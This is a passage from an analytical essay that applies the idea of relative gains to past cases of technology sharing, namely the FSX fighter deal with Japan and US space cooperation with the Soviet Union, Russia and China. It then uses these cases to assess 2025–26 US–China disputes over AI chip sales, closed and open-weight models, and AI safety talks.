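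| Mission-computer source code | Japan gets a version without the design methods and programmers' notes |
| Newer F-16 technology | Japan gets nothing later than the version called Block 40 |
| Engines | Japan buys them for the prototypes; the United States calls production under licence "viable" but does not promise it |
| Wing and other technology derived from the F-16 | The United States gets it free |
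| Japan's four electronic systems | American companies can buy the technology, and Japan's government will not block the sale |

Japan also had to keep technology derived from the F-16 out of its commercial products. This condition was meant to address the critics' fear, but it would have been hard to enforce because engineers who moved from fighters to airliners would take their experience with them.

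### The defenders' reply and the votes

Defenders of the deal argued that companies learn little about building airliners from working on a fighter. The Congressional Research Service reported that the F-16's airframe technology had little direct commercial use. Engineers from McDonnell Douglas, which made both kinds of aircraft, gave similar testimony. A representative of the aerospace industry's trade association added that Japanese companies learned far more about airliners from their joint projects with Boeing.

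They also pointed out that Japan would probably build a fighter anyway. Vernon Lee, who ran the FSX programme at General Dynamics, told Congress that one purpose of working together was "to keep the competition from developing a completely independent capability". Defenders and critics therefore both wanted to hold Japan back, but they disagreed about whether Japan would learn more with American help or without it. Lieshout thought Grieco's formula left out this comparison.

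In May the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted nine to eight against a resolution to block the deal. The full Senate then voted 72 to 27 for a version by Senator Robert Byrd that let the project go ahead on stricter conditions. It would have barred Japan from receiving the most important engine technology and required the American 40 per cent of production to include spare parts. The House passed the same text by 241 to 168.

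Bush vetoed it on 31 July. Bush (1989) warned that reopening the talks would probably do "substantial injury" to the security relationship with Japan. On 13 September the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed, so the deal stood.

The last vote is a poor measure of how many senators feared Japan's gains. Bush had also objected that Byrd's conditions infringed the president's powers, and the White House pressed Republicans not to embarrass a new president. Ten Republicans who had voted for the conditions in May switched sides.

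### Satellites and high-definition television

In 1991 the political scientist Michael Mastanduno compared the FSX with two other disputes in which American officials feared losing an industry to Japan. Officials worried about relative gains in all three, but this concern did not always determine policy. Washington used the threat of trade sanctions to make Japan open its government purchases of satellites to foreign companies. But the Bush administration declined to fund an American programme to catch up in high-definition television, which many expected to revive the electronics industry of whichever country led in it.

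Mastanduno looked for an explanation of the difference inside the American government. In the first two cases, officials could act on their worry by making demands of Japan. In the third, they would have had to subsidise an American industry, which the president's economic advisers opposed on principle. A government's concern about relative gains may therefore be easier to see in what it refuses other countries than in its domestic spending.

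### What Japan learned

Japan chose to write the flight-control software itself. American industry representatives expected this to add one to three years to the schedule and 10 per cent to the development cost. In 1991 the United States also refused most of Japan's requests to build 122 American components under licence, and Japanese companies developed more of their own.

The aircraft moved steadily away from the F-16. By the end of 1990, Japanese engineers were changing more than 95 per cent of the engineering drawings. Mitsubishi designed the wing with almost no help from General Dynamics, and Japanese companies developed the radar and put the electronic systems together. Lorell concluded that Japan had come close to developing its own fighter, which the Pentagon had spent years trying to prevent, and that the critics in Congress had helped Japan do so. Finished drawings show an engineer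 how to make a part but not why it has that shape. By withholding finished technology, the United States gave Japanese engineers a reason to work that out themselves.

Japan's military engineers had wanted their own fighter from the start and would have changed the F-16 as much as they could anyway, so Congress was probably not the main cause. But Lorell thought the cost would probably have forced the engineers to accept many more American parts without the American restrictions.

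The Pentagon had been right about the expense. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1992) found that development costs had already risen by about 70 per cent from the original estimate of $1.1 billion. Lorell expected them to approach $3 billion and expected each production aircraft to cost at least $60 million. South Korea was paying about $43 million for each F-16 it built under licence.

### What the United States got back

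The clearest American gain was financial. By August 1993 American companies had received 46 per cent of the development budget, more than their guaranteed share. In *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997), GAO valued their 40 per cent share of production at about $4.1 billion, but warned that the Air Force's monitoring could not ensure that they would receive the full share.

Japan also sent a great deal of technical information to the United States. Congress had fought for months over access to it, but the Americans made little use of it. By October 1993 the Fort Worth factory, which Lockheed had bought from General Dynamics, had received about 13,000 items. In the early years only two or three engineers routinely looked through them. General Dynamics had estimated that a proper assessment would take about 20 people and $4 million a year, but nobody could find the money.

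The Japanese technology was also less useful than supporters of the deal had suggested. In 1995 Lee called the Japanese wing method unique but not better than American ones. The United States bought five of the radar modules for testing, but by then there was still no clear evidence that Japan could make them more cheaply. Lorell judged that the exchange of specific technologies might turn out about even, but that Japan gained far more from the experience of developing the aircraft.

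### Whether the competitor appeared

Japan did not become a rival to Boeing. Mitsubishi tried to sell its own regional passenger jet but cancelled it in 2023 without delivering one to an airline. Japanese companies remained suppliers to Boeing, which depended on them for large parts of its airliners.

For a time, Japan seemed more likely to become a military competitor. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995) stated in its subtitle that the programme "Enhances Japanese Aerospace Capabilities". Lorell reported plans for an all-Japanese stealth fighter that would fly in 2007 and might compete with the newest American one. But Japan built only 94 production models of the FSX, which it renamed the F-2, exported none, and then ordered the American F-35. Defense Industry Daily's *Japan’s Next F-X Fighters* notes that the technology accompanying the F-35 was very important to the Japanese.

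The experience still gave Japan more choice. In *Japan's Future Fighter Program and the U.S.-Japan Alliance*, Rubinstein (2019) called the next planned fighter Japan's most ambitious yet and saw many obstacles to building it with the United States. In 2022 Japan agreed to develop it with Britain and Italy instead. The Pentagon's fear that Japan would depend less on American weapons makers has therefore come closer to being realised than Prestowitz's fear for the airliner industry. But this took more than thirty years, and there is no sign that Japan is leaving the alliance.

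The 1989 restrictions probably made little difference to Japan's failure to develop an airliner industry, because Japan learned to write the flight-control software that the United States had withheld and still did not succeed with airliners. Selling airliners also requires safety certification, a worldwide repair network and the trust of airlines, and Japan could not have got any of these from F-16 technology.

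### Fighters and AI models

The FSX case suggests that the United States might hesitate to share frontier AI even with Britain or Japan if their companies could become serious competitors. Guaranteeing American companies a share of the work helped make the FSX acceptable to Congress, and a similar guarantee might do the same for an AI deal with an ally. It would help much less with a deal with China, since income for American companies would not reduce the military risk.

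A rival denied a technology can also learn to do without it, as Chan thinks China is doing under American chip controls. But a delay matters more in AI than it did with the FSX. A delay of one to three years is short for a fighter that will fly for decades, but it is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China in AI. Refusing to share AI could therefore be worth a lot to Washington even if it only delayed China's progress by that long.

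American officials could also share only part of the F-16's technology. They reviewed more than 10,000 items of data and withheld about 5 per cent. Developers cannot reliably remove a model's dangerous abilities by going through its weights in this way, so a leader that wanted to share only some of a model's abilities would have to keep the weights and control access to the model.

A trained model's weights resemble the F-16 drawings, except that they can also help with research on the next model. Engineers could show Congress that a fighter had little in common with an airliner, but the developers of a general-purpose model could hardly promise that its medical abilities have no military use.

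Japan's dependence on American protection also helped persuade it to accept new conditions months after signing the original agreement. Its foreign ministry argued that the alliance was too important to risk over an aircraft. China does not depend on American protection, so it could withdraw from a deal on AI if Congress demanded better terms after the two governments had signed it.

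## Space cooperation between rivals, from Apollo–Soyuz to the Wolf Amendment

Japan was an ally when it bargained over the FSX, but in space the United States has dealt with two rivals, first the Soviet Union and later China. Space rockets differ little from those that carry nuclear warheads. American astronauts first flew a joint mission with a Soviet crew in 1975 and still share a space station with Russians. Since 2011, however, Congress has barred NASA from working directly with China.

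### Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon mission

In June 1961, within two weeks of asking Congress to fund a Moon landing, President John F. Kennedy proposed to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that their countries go together. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), Khrushchev reportedly refused, then said "Why not?", and finally insisted that disarmament come first.

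That January, according to Smithsonian Magazine, Kennedy had said that the United States led in space science and technology but the Soviet Union could lift heavier craft into orbit.

Kennedy publicly offered the Soviet Union a joint expedition to the Moon at the United Nations on 20 September 1963. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* describes an analysis that Alton Frye of RAND wrote soon afterwards. Soviet cosmonauts had spent 380 hours in space, compared with little more than 50 for American astronauts, so the Soviet Union might have helped with life-support systems. But Frye thought that combining American and Soviet hardware would cost more and delay the landing well into the 1970s. Soviet engineers could also read about American technology in trade magazines, while Americans knew very little about the Soviet programme. An American official could therefore guess how much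 the Soviet Union would gain from a joint mission, but had too little information to guess how much the United States would gain.

Some critics complained about relative gains. Aviation Week's *The U.S.-Russian Moon Landing That Never Happened (1963)* quotes an editorial by Robert Hotz, who called Soviet contributions to technical meetings "vapid and inconsequential" compared with the data the Soviets had gathered there. In Congress, much of the anger was about Apollo itself. Representative Olin Teague asked whether Kennedy was abandoning the goal of landing by the end of the decade, and told staff that he found cooperating with a rattlesnake just as appealing. A House subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget from the $5.7 billion Kennedy had requested to $4.2 billion. Congress then forbade NASA to spend money on a joint landing with any other country without congressional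 consent.

Khrushchev's son later wrote that his father was receptive to Kennedy's proposal, although the Soviet missile forces firmly opposed it. Soviet leaders dropped the idea after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. They approved a crewed landing of their own only in August 1964, seven months after a new American rocket surpassed theirs in lifting power. The two countries were thus fairly evenly matched when Kennedy made his proposal, but this was not enough to produce a deal.

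### Apollo–Soyuz

The two governments agreed to fly together in May 1972. By then, the United States had landed astronauts on the Moon five times, and the Soviet Moon rocket had failed on all three of its launches. The United States had little left to lose in the race to the Moon, and President Richard Nixon wanted a visible sign of better relations with Moscow.

An American Apollo craft was to dock with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit. Existing docking systems had a probe on one craft and a socket on the other, so the two craft could not swap roles. Engineers from both countries devised a mechanism with two matching halves, either of which could capture the other. According to a planning document at the Ford Library, each country developed its half separately, to an agreed specification for the parts that would meet. NASA also built a module that served as an airlock, because Apollo's cabin held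 low-pressure oxygen while the Soyuz held ordinary air. Each side had to disclose sizes, forces and radio signals at the point of contact, but not how its rockets or guidance systems worked.

The Americans sometimes learned little beyond that. According to Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*, a NASA history of the project, they found out almost by accident that the Soviets planned to have a second Soyuz ready in case the first failed.

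Senator William Proxmire, the most vocal critic in Congress, asked for a complete safety review of the Soyuz. Apollo Explorer reports that he did not want astronauts to risk their lives for vague diplomatic benefits. Two weeks before launch, he released testimony in which a CIA official doubted that the Soviets could control this flight and another mission at once. These objections would have been just as strong if the Soviets had gained nothing from the project. Other critics complained that the Soviets would learn more than they taught, and compared the project to the grain sales of 1972, when Soviet buyers got American wheat at subsidised prices.

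Apollo and Soyuz docked on 17 July 1975, but little cooperation followed. NASA turned to the Space Shuttle, talks about docking one with a Soviet station led to no mission, and President Ronald Reagan let the US–Soviet space agreement expire in 1982 in protest at martial law in Poland. The Space Review calls the flight a minor footnote in a long rivalry. American shuttles did use a later Soviet version of the docking mechanism in the 1990s.

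### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles in flight, partly from space. Soviet leaders had reason to fear even a purely defensive system, because a country that could block retaliation could attack first. Reagan responded by promising to share the technology with them. Walter Mondale, the Democratic presidential candidate in 1984, objected in a televised debate to giving the Soviet Union some of America's most advanced and dangerous technology.

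Reagan set out terms in a letter to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in July 1986. Both countries would keep to research and testing for five years. If either then wanted to deploy defences, it would have to offer a plan for sharing the benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If they could not agree within two years, either could deploy alone. At the Reykjavik summit that October, Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the offer to share seriously, because the United States wouldn't even share oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. The summit ended without agreement over Gorbachev's demand that the American programme stay in the laboratory.

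Gorbachev's inference was sensible, because a government that worries about what a rival will gain from dairy machinery should worry far more about missile defence. The terms gave the Soviet Union little protection, since Washington could have let the talks on sharing fail and then deployed alone. Reagan would have left office before the technology existed. A successor would have had a strong reason to break the promise, because Soviet engineers who knew exactly how the defence worked could have looked for ways past it.

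An American promise to share the benefits of much more capable future AI with China would have similar weaknesses. China would judge the promise partly by what the United States was willing to sell in the meantime.

### Shuttle–Mir and Russia's entry into the space station

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia was left with a working space station, Mir, and hardly any money to run it. The United States had money and shuttles, but the station it had been planning since 1984 was still unbuilt, and in June 1993 the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it.

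On 2 September 1993, Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, agreed to combine their countries' space station plans. American astronauts would first live aboard Mir, for which NASA agreed to pay Russia $400 million over four years. The two countries would then build the International Space Station with Europe, Japan and Canada. NASA also paid for the station's first module, which a Russian company built.

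Gore and Chernomyrdin signed a memorandum on missile exports the same day, an example of issue linkage. Russia had agreed to sell India rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen and the know-how to make them. In response, the United States had imposed sanctions in 1992 on the Russian seller and India's space agency. In the memorandum, Russia agreed to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which supplier countries restrict such exports. It sold India finished engines without the know-how. American officials also hoped that work on the station would keep Russian rocket engineers from taking jobs in countries such as Iran.

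Russia's gains worried Washington less than Soviet gains had. Russia's power was falling whatever NASA paid, and it could already hit any American city with a missile, so working together on the International Space Station would add little to the threat. Russia also had useful experience, since its cosmonauts had spent up to a year at a time in orbit. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* cites the station as a case of rivals pooling resources for a project too costly for one country alone.

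Russia delivered its main module for the International Space Station about two years late because it lacked money. In 2000 Congress, suspecting that Russian companies were helping Iran build missiles, restricted NASA's payments to Russia, but it relaxed the rule in 2005 because NASA needed seats on the Soyuz. After the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had no other way to send astronauts to the station until 2020, and the price of a seat rose above $80 million. While it depended on these flights, the United States could hardly threaten to expel Russia. The partnership has survived the invasion of Ukraine, partly because Russian engines keep the station in orbit and American solar panels supply most of its power.

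India first successfully flew its own hydrogen engine in 2014. Withholding the know-how had delayed the engine for many years but perhaps did little for security, since hydrogen engines take too long to fuel to be practical in missiles.

### American satellites on Chinese rockets

In 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American-made satellites. The rockets were cheap, and satellite owners were short of launchers after the loss of the shuttle Challenger. American monitors had to keep Chinese engineers from examining the satellites.

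Three of these launches failed between 1992 and 1996. Insurers wanted to know the causes before covering more flights, and engineers from the satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, gave China their analyses without the licences that the State Department said they needed. In May 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that this help had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could improve Chinese missiles too. Scholars at Stanford disputed much of the Cox Report's evidence. But the episode shows how hard it is to contain knowledge by guarding an object, because the monitors were watching the satellites when the most useful information was the engineers' explanation of why the rockets had failed.

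Congress had already voted in 1998 to put satellites under the same export rules as weapons, and American satellites soon stopped being launched from China. A European company then began building satellites without American parts, and China launched one in 2007. As in Snidal's argument about other suppliers, the United States gave up its own gain, but China still got some of the benefit. The United States could still withhold the failure analysis, which mattered more to security than the launch fees.

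### The Wolf Amendment

Representative Frank Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, added a ban on cooperation with China to a spending law in April 2011. NASA and the White House science office may not spend money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company. NASA also may not host official Chinese visitors, but it can still join multilateral projects that include China.

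The ban ended very little existing work and mainly affected cooperation that might have come later. Federal Times' *NASA's budget prohibits work with, visitors from China* (2011) reported that NASA suspended its one active agreement with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, on the dynamics of the Earth, along with some joint working groups.

Wolf (2011) told a House hearing that China's army led its space programme and that China spied on American agencies and companies and persecuted religious believers and dissidents. Wolf also said that the United States had held an "enormous advantage" in space since beating the Soviet Union. Physics Today's *US spending bill prohibits some US-China collaborations* (2011) quotes a simpler reason, that "we have nothing to gain" from dealing with China. If so, even the slightest concern about relative gains would justify refusing to cooperate.

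The timing of the ban gives some evidence about Wolf's motives. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wolf Shirks Responsibility for Effects of China Ban*, Wolf supported a visit to China by NASA's head in 2006, but a similar visit in 2010 prompted the ban. China was a one-party state in both years, but its space programme had advanced in between, so the change fits a fear that China was catching up. Partisanship could also explain it, since the president was a Republican, like Wolf, in 2006 and a Democrat in 2010.

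Later versions of the ban allow exceptions. Under the text for fiscal 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), NASA must first consult the FBI. It must then certify that the activity carries no risk of passing China information or technology with national or economic security implications, and that nobody will knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. NASA must send the certification to Congress and the FBI at least 30 days before the activity.

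The technology condition is in one way stricter than Grieco's formula, because it gives no weight to what the United States would gain. NASA could not certify a project worth 8 to the United States and 1 to China if there was any risk that China's gain would include technology that mattered to national or economic security. The human rights condition has nothing to do with relative gains.

Uncertainty about the rules has probably discouraged some cooperation that the law allows, too. In Physics Today's *Ban on US-China space program ties means missed opportunities for NASA*, the China specialist Gregory Kulacki says that many uncontroversial areas of space science could benefit both countries, but people avoid them because they are unsure what the ban covers. In 2013 NASA officials turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference on distant planets, then reversed the decision after other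 scientists protested and Wolf wrote that the law didn't require the exclusion.

### Whether exclusion made China build its own station

China planned its own space station before the Wolf Amendment, although Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) claims in its headline that the amendment was the reason China built one. Chinese leaders approved a crewed programme leading to a station in 1992 and the present station in 2010. China launched a small test station in September 2011, only five months after the ban, and Wolf cited the launch of station components that November as evidence of China's surprising pace.

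The broader claim that exclusion from the International Space Station led China to build its own is harder to dismiss. Washington had kept China out long before 2011, although a Chinese vice-minister said in 2007 that China hoped to join. Membership might have taken up some of the money and engineers that went into the Chinese station. But China had decided to build a station before Russia joined the international one, and being a junior partner would not have given it the same prestige or control. It could also buy help elsewhere, as it did when Russia sold it spacecraft technology in the 1990s. China would very probably have built a station anyway, though perhaps a later or smaller one.

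China finished its Tiangong space station in 2022, and in 2024 it brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon. CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026) reports that China plans a permanent lunar settlement by 2040. China intends to land astronauts on the Moon before 2030, while NASA is aiming for 2028, according to Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in 'New Space Race'*. The ban may have slowed China, since nobody knows how fast it would have progressed with NASA's help, but the ban plainly did not preserve the enormous advantage that Wolf described.

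The United States has meanwhile lost some access to China's space program. Only China has samples from the far side of the Moon. In 2023, NASA used the Wolf Amendment's exception to let its researchers apply for the near-side samples that China collected in 2020, and in April 2025 China agreed to lend some of these to Brown and Stony Brook universities. If the International Space Station retires around 2030 without a successor, Tiangong could be the only permanently crewed station in orbit, and NASA would need a certification or a new law to arrange a visit with China.

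### Contacts in 2025 and 2026

Even exchanging warnings about satellite collisions has been difficult. The Space Review quotes Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, as saying that for political and legal reasons contact with the Chinese agency had been "extremely crude". NASA would send a note saying it would move its satellite and the Chinese one should hold still. *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* reports that on 1 October 2025 Drew's office received the first such warning from China, which offered to move its own satellite. Both countries gain from avoiding a collision, and neither learns much about the other's technology, so concern about relative gains should hinder this kind of contact least.

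In most other respects, the restrictions have tightened. In September 2025 NASA cut off Chinese citizens with American visas from its buildings and computer networks. Around the end of that year, Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* reported that Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council had argued for repeal, partly because export rules already protect sensitive technology. Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute replied that China's army is involved even in its civilian space science. Payload reported no sign of a similar debate in Congress, where the leaders of the space committees support the ban.

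In May 2026 the House Select Committee on China published *Research Security for America's Future in Space*. The committee found that NASA had issued fewer than 50 certifications since the ban began, while NASA-supported researchers had written hundreds of papers with Chinese institutions, possibly in violation of the law. It also commended NASA for setting up a research security office.

In an appendix, the committee argues openly from relative gains, writing that joint research can help the American side "while still delivering far greater strategic value to the Chinese side". Like the Cox Report, it stresses knowledge that never appears in print, such as failed experiments and the reasons for them. But its standards of proof are uneven. It wants specific, measurable evidence of American benefits, yet accepts that Chinese benefits are often hard to quantify. It also asks whether the United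 States could have got the same results from an ally, but not whether China could have learned as much from others, such as European researchers.

### Which conditions went with sharing

| Episode | Who was ahead | What the rival stood to get | Military value to the rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Moon mission, 1963 | Each in some areas | Never settled | Potentially high | No deal |
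| Apollo–Soyuz, 1972–75 | United States | A docking specification and a joint flight | Low | One flight |
| Missile defence, 1983–86 | United States | Technology that did not yet exist | Very high | Gorbachev disbelieved the offer |
| Mir and the space station, from 1993 | United States, except in long flights | Money and a share in a station | Low, as Russia already had missiles | Lasting partnership |
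| Satellite launches in China, from 1988 | United States | Fees, then analyses of failures | High for the analyses | Congress ended it |
| NASA and China, from 2011 | United States, by a shrinking margin | Joint research and contacts | Disputed | Congress barred it |

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree in 1963, when they were most nearly equal, and both successful deals with Moscow came after the United States had pulled ahead. Parity therefore does not explain the pattern, which fits Lieshout's view that states care less about relative gains when the gap in power is wide. China was also well behind in 2011, but it was rising, while Russia was declining in 1993, so the direction of change may matter as much as the size of the gap.

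It seems to have helped when each country could build its own hardware. Apollo and Soyuz needed only a common docking mechanism, and Russia built its own station modules. The Chinese launches also kept the two sides' hardware separate, but they got into trouble when American engineers started explaining failures. Separate hardware does little, though, when leaders see no political reward in cooperating. Nixon wanted better relations with Moscow, and Bill Clinton's administration needed both a reason to save the station and a way to limit Russian missile exports. No president since 2011 has wanted a joint project with China enough to fight Congress over it.

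Six episodes with two rivals are too few to tell which of these conditions matters most. Nearly all of them were present together in 1993, because Russia was weak, had useful hardware and could help Clinton with Congress.

The nearest AI equivalent of the docking specification would be an agreed format for warning of dangerous faults or reporting safety test results. Each country could adopt it without showing the other how its models work. Giving a rival access to a model on the leading country's own computers is harder to separate from sharing capability, because the rival keeps the model's answers.

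## What the United States and China share and withhold now

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly offered the other its country's strongest AI models or the methods for training them. Companies have shared more. American chipmakers sold China their newest AI chips until Washington introduced export controls in 2022, and have since sold it older or weaker ones. Chinese developers publish model weights that anyone, including Americans, can download. Some, such as DeepSeek, have published their strongest models and described how they trained them.

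### Chip sales in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed its H20 for China to be slow enough to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025. According to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026), it let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume sales to China in August in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, after Trump had first asked for 20. In December it agreed to sales of the H200 for 25 per cent of the revenue. By Nvidia's specifications, the H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20, although Nvidia was already selling faster chips elsewhere.

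Chinese companies got hardly any Nvidia H200 chips at first. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes a May Reuters report that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. But Beijing had not approved the purchases, and deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. In August Beijing admitted the first chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

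By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, roughly 13 per cent of an allowance of 75,000.

Then the American side stopped supplying chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules, including those on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The next day Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping any. She did not explain why or say whether sales would resume. American policy still permits some sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed on 20 November that the H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy under licence (AsiaOne,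 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

### Closed models and accusations of copying

The strongest American models are harder for China to get than the chips. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China, and both have said that protecting the American lead is a matter of national security, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In May 2026 Semafor noted a New York Times report that Anthropic had refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos, a model that had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. Anthropic had also limited Mythos to selected organisations in the United States, so the refusal alone is weak evidence that it feared a gain for China more than misuse.

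Chinese developers may obtain some of this capability anyway through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that before the May summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take frontier AI from American companies. China replied to such accusations by saying the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry".

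Distillation without permission does not count as capability sharing, but it gives a government worried about its lead a reason to object even to ordinary commercial use, because any customer could be collecting answers to train a competing model.

### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese companies share their models more freely than American companies do. ABC News reports that most of the leading American models are closed, and that some American businesses use Chinese models.

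The best of these models are still behind the best American ones, so they add little to American capabilities at the frontier. American businesses mainly gain cheaper tools, and American developers can study whatever methods the Chinese companies describe. China gains users and influence. Fudan University argues that Chinese software tools and cloud services may spread along with the models. Asia Times (2026) reports that at a July conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the developing world.

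From China's point of view, open release may bring a relative gain as well as an absolute one. A rival that already has something better gains little from a free copy, while China can win over countries that have nothing as good. If this is an important motive, Chinese companies would probably publish less once they match or surpass American ones, though they might also do so for commercial reasons. Alibaba published smaller models in 2025 but kept Qwen3-Max, its strongest that year, closed. OpenAI did much the same in August of that year, when it published two open-weight models and kept its best for paying customers.

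Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open models to counter China. An American open model would be available in China too, so he was in effect arguing for accepting some Chinese gain in order to compete for users in other countries.

| What | Who provides it | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest AI chips | United States | Withheld |
| H200 chips | United States | Licences possible, but Nvidia is not shipping |
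| Strongest closed models | United States | Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China |
| Open-weight models | Mostly China | Free to download |
| Warnings of AI incidents | Both | Channel agreed, but neither side has defined an incident |

### Whether chip sales widen or narrow the lead

Opponents of chip sales argue that China has enough engineers and electricity but too little computing power, which the sales supply. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made a version of this argument just after the May summit when, according to Fudan University, he called it "dumb" to sell such technology to a country that might work out how to copy it and then overtake the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep the chip restrictions to slow China down, although he thinks that pacing AI development worldwide will require China's cooperation.

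Supporters of selling chips to China say that refusing to sell helps China more than selling does. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that in April Jensen Huang, speaking as Nvidia's chief executive, said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that without competition from Nvidia, Huawei would have the whole Chinese market to itself and could use the profits to compete abroad. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology.

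Both camps are reasoning about relative gains. They disagree about how many Chinese chips each American chip replaces. Suppose a year of sales is worth 3 units to the United States and gives China chips worth 8. Let d be the share of those 8 units that Chinese chipmakers would otherwise have supplied. China's net gain is then 8(1 − d), and the American relative gain is

3 − 8(1 − d) = 8d − 5

If American chips replace no Chinese chips, d is 0 and the United States falls behind by 5. If they replace Chinese chips one for one, d is 1, China gains nothing on balance, and the United States moves ahead by 3. Neither country gains on the other when d is 0.625. Over a longer period d could exceed 1, because a chipmaker that loses orders also loses money and experience it needs for its next design.

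In the short run, d is probably low. Chinese chips made up a little over 41 per cent of China's AI chip shipments in 2025, according to Fudan University, and Chinese companies still want more computing power than they can get. If Chinese factories can sell every chip they make, an imported chip doesn't replace a Chinese one. Supporters therefore have to argue that imports would slow Huawei's growth in the longer run.

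That argument has two weaknesses. First, Beijing can decide how many American chips to let in, so it can admit enough to relieve a shortage without Huawei losing orders. It did something close to this in 2026. Sacks said in December 2025 that China seemed to be rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. Second, if AI soon does much of the work of improving AI, computing power in the next two years will matter more than the state of Huawei's factories in ten years. The opponents' case is stronger on both points, though it would be weaker if AI progress turned out to be slow.

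Companies on both sides of the debate over selling AI chips to China have clear commercial interests. Nvidia wants Chinese customers, and its spending on federal lobbying rose nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025, according to Bauerle Danzman. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use the chips.

Bauerle Danzman doubts that the administration was considering the American lead at all. On this account, it was selling access to raise money. Some of the evidence fits this view. A 25 per cent charge brings in money for the Treasury but does not make the chips any slower, so it does nothing to address concerns about Chinese computing power. Joe Biden's administration, by contrast, had said openly that it wanted as large a lead as possible in critical technologies, a more ambitious goal than that of Grieco's defensive states, which would settle for not losing ground.

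Allowing H200 sales looks like a compromise between officials who wanted the revenue and officials who wanted to hold China back. Revenue alone can't explain the decision, because Chinese companies would presumably have paid more for Nvidia's newest chips, and Trump still refused to allow their sale.

### Why China hesitates to buy

China's government presents itself as the side that favours cooperation. In July Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards for AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. When Amodei proposed in September to slow AI development while keeping the chip restrictions, China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But the government kept out most of the H200 chips that Chinese companies had permission to buy.

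Fudan University gives three reasons for China's reluctance to buy the chips. They had to pass through the United States for testing, and Chinese officials worried that they might be tampered with or fitted with a backdoor. Paying a share of the price to the American government would also have meant accepting its authority over the terms of supply. Beijing also did not want to build important computing centres on foreign chips that might stop arriving.

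Tampering is a form of cheating, so independent inspection might relieve the worry about it, but inspection would not reduce dependence. Kress's announcement in November showed that the risk of dependence was real, since Chinese buyers lost their supply and Nvidia gave no reason. The expectation that sales will make China dependent is central both to Huang and Sacks's case for selling and to Beijing's very similar case against buying.

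A relative gain for one country is an equal relative loss for the other, so two governments that cared only about relative gains would never agree on a sale unless they disagreed about its effects. For most of 2026, either the United States or China was holding up sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. Chinese companies bought large numbers only in the few months between Beijing loosening its restrictions and Nvidia stopping shipments.

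### The Beijing summit in May

The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The governments held no second round of talks after Trump returned to office in 2025, according to Fudan University.

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume talks. Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and terrorists from getting the most powerful models. That shared threat gives both countries a reason to cooperate that has little to do with which is ahead.

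But Bessent also tied the talks to the American lead. Lawder reports for Reuters that Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He may have meant that a leading China would see no need to talk, or that the United States would not want to negotiate from behind. Either way, he expected a state's position in the race to affect even its willingness to discuss safety.

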